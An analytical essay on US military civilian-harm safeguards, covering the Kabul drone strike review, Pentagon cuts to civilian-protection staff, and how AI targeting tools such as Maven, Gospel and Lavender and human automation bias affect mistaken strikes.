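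Central Command acknowledged possible civilian casualties about six hours after the attack, but its analysts had already gone further. They reported possible civilian deaths within minutes, and within three hours they assessed that at least three children had died, as Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* recounts from documents that the New York Times obtained. McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike. By then reporters had contradicted the official version after visiting the house, where they could ask neighbours about the people who had lived there.

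### What Said found

Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, ordered a further review, led by Said, the Air Force's inspector general. In 45 days his team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part in the strike. The report remains secret, but the Pentagon released a one-page summary, the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). It blames "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns" and finds no violation of law.

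Said's legal reasoning follows the American standard of honest and reasonable belief. He found that everyone he interviewed had truly believed the car was a threat, that the danger to the airport was real, and that the conclusion was "not unreasonable" given the evidence they had. He added that whenever he asked people why they had made a decision, they gave a logical answer.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because people affected by confirmation bias can usually explain each step. Each new observation does fit what they already believe. It is harder to say whether the observations justified killing the driver. Just Security found it hard to understand how a common car, a bag and some water could have seemed like definitive confirmation. The Intercept (2021) called the evidence behind such strikes "often razor thin". Said would probably reply that his critics know the strike's outcome,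 and that a bomb had just killed 13 of the strike cell's colleagues.

He found that the main failure was in linking the intelligence to a particular house and car, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. McKenzie had defended the link to the house, saying that the compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K and that rockets were launched from there the next day. The two generals may disagree about the house, but nobody can check without the full report. The military never found the Corolla that the intelligence described.

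As in Uruzgan, some of the people watching could not easily speak to those deciding. The support teams could add context only through a secure chat channel. Public accounts differ on where the decision was made. Air & Space Forces Magazine places the strike cell in Qatar, while Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that its commander was in Kabul.

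Said recommended better sharing of information, a review of how strike cells check for civilians, and steps against confirmation bias, including a red team inside the strike cell. The Associated Press (2021) quoted him describing someone "pushing back a little bit" and pointing out that an activity "could also be very benign". This person would in effect ask how often innocent drivers do the same thing.

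However, this is a weak check by the three tests of independence. The red team would watch the same video as everyone else, work for the same commander, and be able to argue against the attack but not delay it. The experiments on devil's advocates also suggest that someone assigned to disagree helps less than someone who has real doubts. A defense official told the Associated Press that Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. Said also confined his recommendations to quick defensive strikes in cities, not targets that staff prepare from a database over months.

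Hina Shamsi, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer who represented the families, told Common Dreams (2021) that the recommendations neither remedied the harm nor made a repeat less likely. Just Security criticised the secrecy, contrasting it with the long report that the military had released on Kunduz. It also objected to putting an Air Force general, Said, in charge because the Air Force is central to drone warfare. Said had no direct connection to operations in Afghanistan, which gave him some independence, but he was still judging the kind of work his own service does. He recommended no discipline and left that decision to commanders. In December 2021 Austin accepted their advice to punish nobody.

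### The civilian-harm plan

In January 2022 Austin ordered a wider overhaul, which The Washington Times (2022) traced to the Kabul strike. Nine studies, the first from 2013, had also shaped it, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026). That August the Department of Defense published the resulting *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*, which contained 11 objectives and 133 actions to be finished by the end of September 2025. In December 2023 a department-wide instruction, DoDI 3000.17, turned much of the plan into standing policy. Congress had already required such a policy, and it separately ordered the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

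The money paid mainly for staff. Combatant commands hired civilian harm mitigation and response officers, who convened working groups and advised on plans. Central Command's team had ten members. The Army-run Center had 40 civilians, troops and contractors at the start of 2025 and shared its expertise with the commands. Joint Special Operations Command, which runs many of the most sensitive raids and strikes, had its own civilian-harm office, and some specialists worked in the teams that developed targets. The Army also reopened a school for red teams, whose first course ran for six weeks in the autumn of 2023.

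Some of these people brought separate evidence about the "civilian environment", meaning where people live, study, get treatment and fetch water. An ordinary target folder may contain little of this. A specialist with a current map of schools could in principle have found an error that everyone else had copied from the same record, but only if a commander let the specialist see the target in time.

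Whether the staff had interests separate from the commander's depended on their office. A civilian-harm officer at Central Command worked for the commander whose targets were in question. The Center's staff did not, but they had no regular role in approving targets. Nobody in the programme could stop a strike, because that authority stayed with commanders. Like the screeners in Uruzgan or the officer who telephoned Naples before the Belgrade bombing, they could only try to persuade a commander.

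Red teams came closer on paper, since the plan made them an independent function meant to prevent mistaken identification. However, US intelligence doctrine defines a red team as an "ad hoc" element, and the plan made red teaming a formal step in the targeting cycle only "at times". As with vetting, a target was challenged only if someone decided it needed to be.

The programme was already behind schedule before the cuts. The Inspector General judged that by February 2025 the department had mostly completed 7 of the 11 objectives and partly completed the other 4. Hiring was slow, and the steering committee did not settle which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Only 3 of 10 combatant commands could show that they had at least partly included the civilian environment in their operational or contingency plans.

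The Joint Staff was supposed to standardise the words that operations and intelligence staff use for levels of certainty, so that "probably" would mean the same thing to an analyst and a pilot. This would have mattered in every case in the earlier sections. The Inspector General concluded that the work had not met the plan's intent. The Joint Staff disputed this but, according to the Inspector General, supplied no new evidence.

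### From ten people to one

Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025. The next month, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each sent him proposals to abolish or sharply reduce the Center. The Army also wanted to drop the plan and the 2023 instruction. In May, the department asked Congress to repeal the law requiring the Center, and in June it proposed budget cuts for civilian-harm work across the commands.

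By April 2026 Hegseth had still not announced a decision, but the proposal alone had apparently been enough to stop much of the work. The Inspector General found that the steering committee had stopped meeting and that staff had left or moved to other jobs. The Army had halted its funding for red-team instructors and for a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025. An official at one command said that it had largely given up its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. Another did not want to spend money on a programme that might soon change.

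The staffing figures come from sources of uneven quality. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) draws on the Center's annual report, which the Pentagon had not published. According to AOL's *Centcom office focused on reducing civilian deaths cut from 10 employees to 1*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who now heads Central Command, confirmed to a Senate committee that its team had been cut. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to Hegseth, senators gave a figure for the commands as a whole. Torre News' *Pentagon gutted civilian watchdogs before Iran school strike* repeats what current and former civilian-protection officers told Politico.

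| Staff | Before | After | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center | 40 | 9 | Its annual report, seen by The Intercept |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1 | Cooper's testimony |
| All combatant commands | Not given | Down more than 90 per cent | Senators' letter |
| Whole department | About 200 | Under 40 | Officers speaking to Politico |

Hvylya, summarising an Economist investigation, puts Central Command's team at a third of its former strength, which conflicts with the second row. The Economist may have counted people who still did some of the work alongside other duties. Cooper's figure is better supported because he runs the command and had no reason to exaggerate the cut.

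The senators also wrote that the cuts had closed the civilian-harm office at Joint Special Operations Command and removed specialists from the teams that develop targets. If so, these losses probably matter more than the overall reduction in staff, because these people worked closely enough on targets to object before an attack.

Hegseth also removed the armed services' top uniformed lawyers in February 2025, and The Intercept (2026) counts this among the measures that weakened civilian protection. He said at the time that he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. These officers ran the corps from which commanders draw their legal advisers and influenced whom it promoted, but they did not review individual targets. Their removal may have made advisers more reluctant to object, though there is no direct evidence of that, and even a lawyer willing to object would have missed a wrong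 entry in the database.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Hegseth's main reason was that these offices did not add to "lethality", his priority for the armed forces. A more careful argument for cutting some of them is that specialists prevent few deaths at commands that are not conducting strikes, and the Inspector General noted that most combatant commands had not carried out any recently. But Central Command was conducting strikes, and it lost nine of its ten people doing this work. Officials at the Joint Staff and the commands also told the Inspector General that misidentifying targets wastes munitions and increases the risk to the mission, so a check on identification has some value even if lethality is the priority.

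Cooper told the Senate instead that the nine people were helping the command to move "from compliance to culture" and were still working to reduce civilian casualties. Spreading the expertise around might work if the nine kept the time and standing to object. But the command appears to have lost some of its ability to learn about harm. The Intercept reported that in May 2026 Cooper said he had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools in Iran. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties, after 13,629 munitions had been used. Iran would be hard to investigate with any number of staff, but outsiders such as the monitoring group Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents there.

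The department also says it is obeying the law. The Inspector General wrote that without the plan's staff and tools, the department "may not comply" with its own required policy. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. The Joint Staff replied to the Inspector General that the department's offices still met their statutory requirements. The policy chief said reviews were under way and rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance, but neither reply explained how nine people would do the work of 40.

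The Inspector General's independence is open to question. Just Security points out that the administration dismissed the previous inspector general during the evaluation, and that his successor had been affiliated with the administration. An office friendly to the administration would have had more reason to soften criticism than to invent it, so the criticism is, if anything, more credible.

It is much harder to show whether the cuts have killed anyone. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) argues that the cuts have contributed to more civilian casualties. Airwars tracked reports of at least 224 civilian deaths in 52 days of American strikes on Yemen in the spring of 2025, about as many as in the previous 23 years, but the United States was also attacking far more intensively. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's civilian-harm assessments until the cuts, told ProPublica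 that he couldn't help thinking of what-ifs after the Minab strike. A full team at Central Command could have caught that error only if someone had asked it to review the target, and a defense official told The Intercept that Hegseth's subordinates would have sidelined even a fully staffed Center.

The people who remained at the Center turned partly to software, building a prototype AI assistant to analyse data on the civilian environment. In an Army exercise, it cut the time needed for an assessment by 97 per cent. That figure measures speed and does not by itself show whether the assistant would notice that a barracks had become a school.

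### The agency that contradicted the president

Like the civilian-harm staff, intelligence analysts could produce work that embarrassed a commander. On 22 June 2025 American forces bombed three nuclear sites in Iran, and within hours President Trump declared they had "obliterated" the country's nuclear programme. A preliminary DIA damage assessment then leaked. According to Just Security's *Intelligence Implications of the Shifting Iran Strike Narrative*, the DIA judged that the attack had delayed the programme by less than six months. The bombs had sealed the entrances to two sites without collapsing the underground buildings, and Iran had moved much of its enriched uranium beforehand.

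The DIA wrote the assessment within 24 hours, gave it low confidence and did not coordinate it with other agencies. CIA director John Ratcliffe responded that a "historically reliable" source had reported that several key facilities were destroyed and would take years to rebuild. Just Security observes that both judgements could be right. Iran might need years to rebuild the three sites but only months to resume work towards a bomb, because it would not need all of them.

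Disputes of this kind are normal and often useful. Just Security's *What Counts as a Win?* reports that in 1991 Central Command relied on pilots' reports when it claimed to have destroyed nearly half of Iraq's elite armoured divisions. CIA analysts, who had not flown the missions and worked separately from satellite images, found far less damage, and the ground war showed that many of the tanks still worked. Pressure to report success is not new either. During the Obama administration, intelligence analysts complained that Central Command wanted a rosier picture of the war against the Islamic State.

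In 2025 the president's press secretary called the assessment "flat-out wrong" and blamed a "low-level loser in the intelligence community" for the leak. The FBI opened an investigation, and the administration said it would share less intelligence with Congress. In August Hegseth dismissed the DIA's director, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse.

The public record establishes all of that, but not the reason for the dismissal. Officials cited a loss of confidence without publicly tying it to Iran, and at about the same time Hegseth removed two other senior officers who had no part in the assessment. The case for a link rests on the sequence of events and on an unnamed source quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike on school in Iran*. The source said that the DIA had carried out the review without an express request from Central Command, assuming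 this was its usual job, and that Hegseth and the White House became upset with the agency's leaders once the press reported the result. There was also a precedent in May 2025, when Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, fired two senior officials of the National Intelligence Council after it contradicted the president's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Retaliation is therefore a reasonable suspicion, but it has not been established.

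Cohen's source also infers that senior leaders did not order the DIA's usual in-depth damage review after the 2026 school strike because they wanted to avoid another such report. But a US official told Cohen that an investigation from outside Central Command had replaced the review.

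## Software that proposes targets, 2017–2025

While the Pentagon expanded and then cut its civilian-harm staff, it was also buying software to find and prepare targets. Most of this software is decision support, meaning it gathers, ranks or recommends while a person keeps formal authority to decide. That leaves it outside the rules governments have discussed for autonomous weapons. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), countries at a UN conference in November 2026 were deciding whether to negotiate a treaty, but the UN definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target.

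News reports use "AI targeting" for four different jobs, and a reviewer can check some of them much more easily than others.

| Job | What the output means | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Something that looks like a truck is at this spot in the image | The image |
| Combining sources | These records concern the same place or person | The date and origin of each record, if the system keeps them |
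| Scoring people or places | This person resembles people already listed as militants | Other evidence about the person, but seldom how the score arose |
| Ranking targets and weapons | This target matters more, and this aircraft can reach it soonest | Distance, time and fuel, but not whether the file describes the target correctly |

For the hypothetical barracks, an object detector would find a two-storey building, which nobody doubted was there. A scoring program might rate it as probably military because it shares a wall with a naval base, which only repeats the analyst's reasoning. A ranking program would start from the label "barracks" and calculate which ship could hit it first. Combining sources could expose a mistake only if one source was newer than the record and not derived from it.

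### Project Maven starts with drone video

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch. Some of it was never seen, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. People marked objects by hand in 150,000 images, a figure that Wikipedia's *Project Maven* gives for December 2017, and developers trained software on these examples. In each new frame, the software draws a box around anything that resembles the objects it was trained to find and labels it, for example as a "vehicle", so that an analyst can examine it.

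A software label such as "vehicle" gives much less information than a decision to attack requires. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor told NPR that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The friends died and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle and people decided that it was a threat, though they might never have noticed it without the software.

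Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the project day to day, wanted more than faster viewing. Poor records of roadside bombs, the main cause of American deaths in those wars, had infuriated him. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence side and deliver AI "straight to operations". Bypassing intelligence staff matters because vetting depends on their being separate enough from operations to disagree, although they did not prevent the strikes on al-Shifa or the Belgrade embassy.

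### What the accuracy figures measure

The accuracy figures in public circulation come from tests that differ a good deal:

| Software or people tested | Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| First Maven models | New terrain, uncertain conditions | Below 30%, at times below 10% |
| Air Force experiment, reported 2021 | Real conditions | About 25% |
| Maven, reported 2024 | Overall | About 60% |
| Maven, reported 2024 | Bad weather or poor visibility | Below 30% |
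| Human analysts, reported 2024 | Overall | 84% |

The figures for the first models come from Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny, and the rest come from Military Times. The Air Force software was the most worrying because it reported 90 per cent confidence in its answers. A reviewer checking 100 of them would have expected about 10 mistakes and found about 75. According to Defense One, the Air Force had trained the software on a single missile seen at an angle, then tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above by a different sensor. The confidence figure was a poor guide to accuracy once conditions changed, and a reviewer could not have known this from the figure alone.

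Bloomberg's 2024 comparison came from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and concerned the recognition of tanks; the bad weather was snow. It doesn't show that analysts would do better without Maven, because they have far more images than they can examine. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Software that finds 60 per cent of the tanks in images nobody would otherwise open is an improvement.

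A single accuracy figure does not show how often a detector labels a tractor as a tank, which is the more important number for civilians because this error endangers farmers. The figure combines these errors with overlooked tanks, which endanger soldiers.

Maven has probably improved since then. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which soldiers tried the software and developers revised it, for example after soldiers noticed that it did worse when the weather changed. But Military Times still relied on the 2024 figures in 2026. CSIS writes that the wider system's performance has by all accounts improved dramatically, but gives no accuracy figure.

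### From video labels to the Maven Smart System

Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data company, took over as the main contractor and built the Maven Smart System, the platform the US military uses to combine intelligence and prepare targets. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drone video, radar and intercepts. An officer can select a detected object on a map, compare the aircraft or artillery that could hit it, order the strike and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in 2026 that this used to take eight or nine systems, and people had to move detections between them by hand.

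Removing that manual work also removes chances to copy something wrongly. In Kunduz the no-strike list was correct but the gunship crew never received it, a failure that a shared map might well have prevented. But if a label is wrong, a shared map shows everyone the same error, and 179 sources look like strong corroboration even if several of them go back to one old record. The staff who checked the Belgrade coordinates knew that they were comparing two records, but staff who see everything on one screen may not notice that they are making a comparison.

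The best-known claim about the system is Probasco's report that the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting cell, with about 20 people, matched the performance of the cell of over 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps did this in exercises, with simulations and live fire at practice targets. The result is good evidence that the software saves labour but weak evidence about misidentification, since nobody at a practice range has to work out whether a target has become a school.

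Army leaders also hoped to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss a target. Probasco presented this in 2024 as a goal, but Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) describes it as something Maven can already do, citing a 2025 speech by the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. With 20 people, each would have

3,600 seconds × 20 / 1,000 = 72 seconds per decision

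Manson said the system could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). "Process" could mean anything from displaying a target to approving it. But at about 20 targets a session, vetting 5,000 a day would take 250 daily sessions. Vetting could not keep pace, and commands are not required to slow down for it.

Language models also change what a reviewer has to check. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude to classified networks, and Claude has since supplied the system's language functions. Analysts can ask it questions in plain English and receive a summary or suggested courses of action. An analyst can check a box on a video frame by looking at the frame, but to check a summary she has to open the documents behind it, which takes much of the time the summary saved.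 According to Military Times, the model also ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. A justification that starts from the code "barracks" could be well argued and still wrong, whether a model or a lawyer drafted it.

In 2026 the government ordered its agencies to stop using Claude within six months, after Anthropic refused to drop limits on its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Palantir says its software works with any company's model. If so, results from testing the system with one model may not apply when another replaces it.

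### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Maven detects objects in images. According to press reports, two Israeli systems go further towards proposing targets. Gospel suggests buildings and other sites, and Lavender marks individual people.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Gospel had produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, whereas staff had earlier found about 50 a year in Gaza. In November 2023 +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, quoted a former intelligence officer who called the result a "mass assassination factory". The military said that Gospel extracts intelligence quickly and gives a recommendation to a human researcher, with the aim that the two match completely. A complete match is an ambiguous measure of quality, because it could mean either that both are right or that the researcher has stopped checking.

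The claims about Lavender come from Yuval Abraham's April 2024 report in +972, which drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise the score. They said Lavender had marked 37,000 people at its peak.

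According to the officers, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that about 90 per cent had links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer, whom Airwars also quotes, said they spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers mostly used the time to confirm that the target was a man.

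The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It told the Guardian, which had early access to the officers' accounts, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom forces may attack. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

This partly matches the account of the officers, who also described a list of unconfirmed names but complained that the army treated it as confirmed. The two sides contradict each other on whether the software made predictions. A 2023 talk by a colonel in Israel's signals intelligence unit gives the officers some support. The Guardian later reported that he had described software that starts from known militants, looks for people who resemble them, ranks the results and sets a threshold, though he insisted that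 people made the decisions. The public has only anonymous testimony and an official description of the rules to judge how long officers spent on each name. Both could be accurate, because a rule that requires an independent examination does not show how long one took in October 2023.

### How a cutoff turns scores into a list

Because a score alone does not separate militants from civilians, someone has to choose a cutoff, and that choice determines both the length of the list and the share of people on it who are wrongly included. As an invented example, suppose software scores all 100,000 adults in a city, 3,000 of whom are militants.

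| Cutoff | Militants listed | Civilians listed | Total | Share of list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1,200 | 50 | 1,250 | 4% |
| 80 | 2,100 | 240 | 2,340 | 10% |
| 70 | 2,700 | 970 | 3,670 | 26% |

At a cutoff of 70, the software wrongly lists 1 per cent of the 97,000 civilians. Those 970 people make up 26 per cent of the list, so a developer could truthfully report a 1 per cent error rate, and a critic a 26 per cent error rate, for the same software.

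When the cutoff drops from 80 to 70, the list gains 600 militants and 730 civilians. More than half of the new names are therefore wrong, but someone who had tested the list at 80 would still quote an error rate of 10 per cent. The officers told +972 that Lavender's cutoff also moved, and that the number of people marked depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. If the army lowered the cutoff after the sample check, the error rate from that check no longer applied to the list.

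Taken at face value, the reported error rate means

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people

marked by mistake. This is not an estimate of wrongful deaths. Israel did not attack everyone on the list, and the figure also leaves out people who died because they were near someone on it. According to +972's sources, the army at one stage accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so those bystanders could far outnumber the people marked by mistake. The military replied that it assesses each strike individually and does not carry out those with excessive expected harm.

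The 10 per cent error rate is also uncertain. If the sample was 300 names, chance leaves a plausible range of about 7 to 14 per cent, or 2,600 to 5,200 people. A larger problem is that the checkers may have counted too few cases as errors. One of +972's sources said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run interior ministry, whom he didn't consider militants. A checker who asked only whether a man was linked to Hamas would have marked a civil defence worker as correctly identified, though working for a Hamas-run government does not by itself make someone a lawful target. If the checkers used the same intercepts and phone records as the software, they would also have missed cases where it flagged someone who had acquired a militant's old phone. The check would then have measured how often people agreed with the software given the same evidence.

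Accepting the lists after only a brief check would have saved the army a lot of analysts' time. If twenty analysts divided 37,000 names and spent an hour on each, every analyst would need 1,850 hours, or most of a working year. At 20 seconds per name, each would need about ten hours. Checking that a name belongs to a man removes some errors, but it would not catch a policeman, a cousin with the same name or a male nurse. Such a short review also makes automation bias more likely, which is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

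### A death in Iraq and a missing record

The US military apparently does not record which of its strikes used AI, so there is no error rate for them, not even a disputed one. On the night of 2 February 2024, US aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone had killed three Americans in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that month that computer vision had helped find the targets. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student, and killed him. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed a civilian in the strikes and sent his family a letter of condolence.

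When Airwars and the Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson replied that an investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

The two replies can both be true if the investigators never asked about the software, although Airwars treats them as contradictory. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and found none that explored the technology behind the choice of target. The case therefore does not establish that AI contributed to al-Rawi's death, but it suggests that an investigator who wanted to find out would have no record to check. In 2025 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's director said that the agency had created a standard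 label for intelligence products made with AI. The label would help such an investigator only if staff copied it into the record of each strike.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Without such records, researchers can only compare periods. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson. Shabibi compared Airwars' data for the two years on either side of that date in *Maven's dawn*, which The Intercept also published as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). Bot Mutiny summarises the figures:

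| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, the later period would have seen

153 × 25 / 64 = 60 deaths

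Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and 19 to a higher toll per strike. The rise from 1 in 7 strikes (about 9 of 64) to 1 in 5 (about 31 of 153) could easily be chance, since a gap that large would appear roughly one time in four even if the underlying rate had not changed.

The rules for strikes changed too. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed the rule that commanders must be nearly certain no civilian would be hurt. The Nation adds that a person no longer had to pose a threat to the United States to be a target, and that other agencies had to vet fewer attacks beforehand. Officers lower in the chain of command gained the power to approve strikes. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* (2019) found that reported air strikes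 increased dramatically after the March directive, which came nine months before Maven.

Those nine months fall in Shabibi's "before" period, which therefore mixes two sets of rules. Comparing the last nine months before Maven with the first nine months after it would separate the two changes better, though each group would contain very few strikes. The comparison would still not show how much anyone used the software. Developers had first trained it on drone footage from Somalia, so it may have worked better there than in new terrain. If it was as inaccurate as the early figures suggest, crews may have ignored it.

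The death counts depend on the standard of evidence. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived summary of the campaign since 2007, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from reports that Airwars rated fair or the US military confirmed. Shabibi's minimum is 104 for four years alone, so he probably included weaker allegations. The US military has confirmed five civilian deaths in the whole campaign. These counts differ by much more than any effect Maven could plausibly have had.

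Shabibi concedes that other factors contributed and that the Pentagon's secrecy makes it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role. He concludes more firmly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The data support that conclusion, but they also provide no evidence that Maven increased harm, as a reader might infer from the headlines.

### The case that software protects civilians

Supporters of these tools say they protect civilians, a stronger claim than that the evidence is inconclusive, but the two cited here offered no measurements. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven is critical to protecting civilians in war. The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that a defense official called it a "better layer of protection" than what it replaced, and presents the remark alongside the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

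The reasoning behind the claim is stronger than the evidence. Cukor said in 2026 that before these systems people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software does the gathering, analysts could in principle use the hours they save to ask how old an image is or who else uses a building. But the commander decides how that time is used, and can put it towards more targets instead. Central Command hit over 1,000 targets in the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, which CSIS counts as ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. This suggests at least some of the time went into hitting more targets. Manson told GZERO Media that the pace was quietly eroding people's ability to cross-check.

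Software can also search more widely than a targeting team. Albergotti argues that it would probably not have made the human error behind the Minab strike, because a closer comparison of satellite images, or even an internet search, could have revealed the school. This is plausible, and such checks would add separate evidence. But developers had designed the military's AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed sites already on a list, whose records are likely to be the oldest.

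## How well people catch a machine's errors

The usual answer to worries about targeting software is that a person reviews what it proposes. How much this protects anyone depends on how often that person notices the software's errors. Psychologists have studied how well people catch a machine's errors since the 1990s, at first mostly with airline cockpits in mind. Two military accidents show that a person overseeing a machine can fail in opposite ways.

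### The Vincennes and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that both airliners and fighters used. The crew took it for an attacking fighter, and the captain ordered two missiles fired at it. It was Iran Air Flight 655, and all 290 people aboard died.

The ship's Aegis system, which tracks aircraft by radar and computer, had recorded the flight correctly. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, outside its normal corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found it was climbing, inside the corridor, at a lower speed. The crew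 also remembered a military identification code, but according to Snopes, every console had shown a code that military and civilian aircraft share. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that sailors under the pressure of combat had misread the radar data and passed their errors on to the captain. They most likely misread it because they expected an attack.

The crew that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 had readings of the aircraft's height, speed and code from the Aegis system, and had to work out for themselves what these meant. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes too far in saying that Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this, because civilian and military aircraft share the code. The way the system presented the readings may have been partly to blame for the crew's mistake. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci promised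 to modify the displays and to give operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Nobody was disciplined, and a memorandum in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative censure.

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot, a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft, can run almost automatically, and its software had classified both jets as enemy missiles. In a third incident, a battery wrongly tracked another American fighter, which then bombed the battery's radar, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The U.S. Army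 Research Laboratory put attacks on friendly aircraft at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the invasion, which is consistent with Patriots engaging two friendly jets and about nine Iraqi missiles.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot missile system's performance and found that "the operating protocol was largely automatic" and that operators had learned to trust the system, as quoted in MIT Technology Review. Their officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied, the Army acknowledged in a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). According to SpaceNews, nobody could combine the Patriot radar's data with data from other battlefield sensors. A crew that doubted a classification had very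 little time to check it and, without the other sensors' data, little to compare it with.

The data on the Vincennes were correct, but the crew still saw an attack in them. Training the crew to trust their consoles more might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crews had already had that kind of training, and they accepted data that were wrong.

### Students, pilots and cadets

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, reproduced the kind of failure seen with Patriot in a laboratory. They had 80 students use a basic flight simulator and gave half of them a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. Students made an error of omission if they did nothing when it failed to report a problem, and an error of commission if they followed a recommendation that the instruments contradicted.

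Students with the computer missed about 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with about 3 per cent for students without it. Those with the computer also followed its wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time. They could see the instruments throughout, and the instruments were always right, but they had stopped looking at them.

Professional pilots also make both kinds of error. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and erred less, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. Some pilots later falsely remembered seeing warning signs, much as the Vincennes crew falsely remembered a military code.

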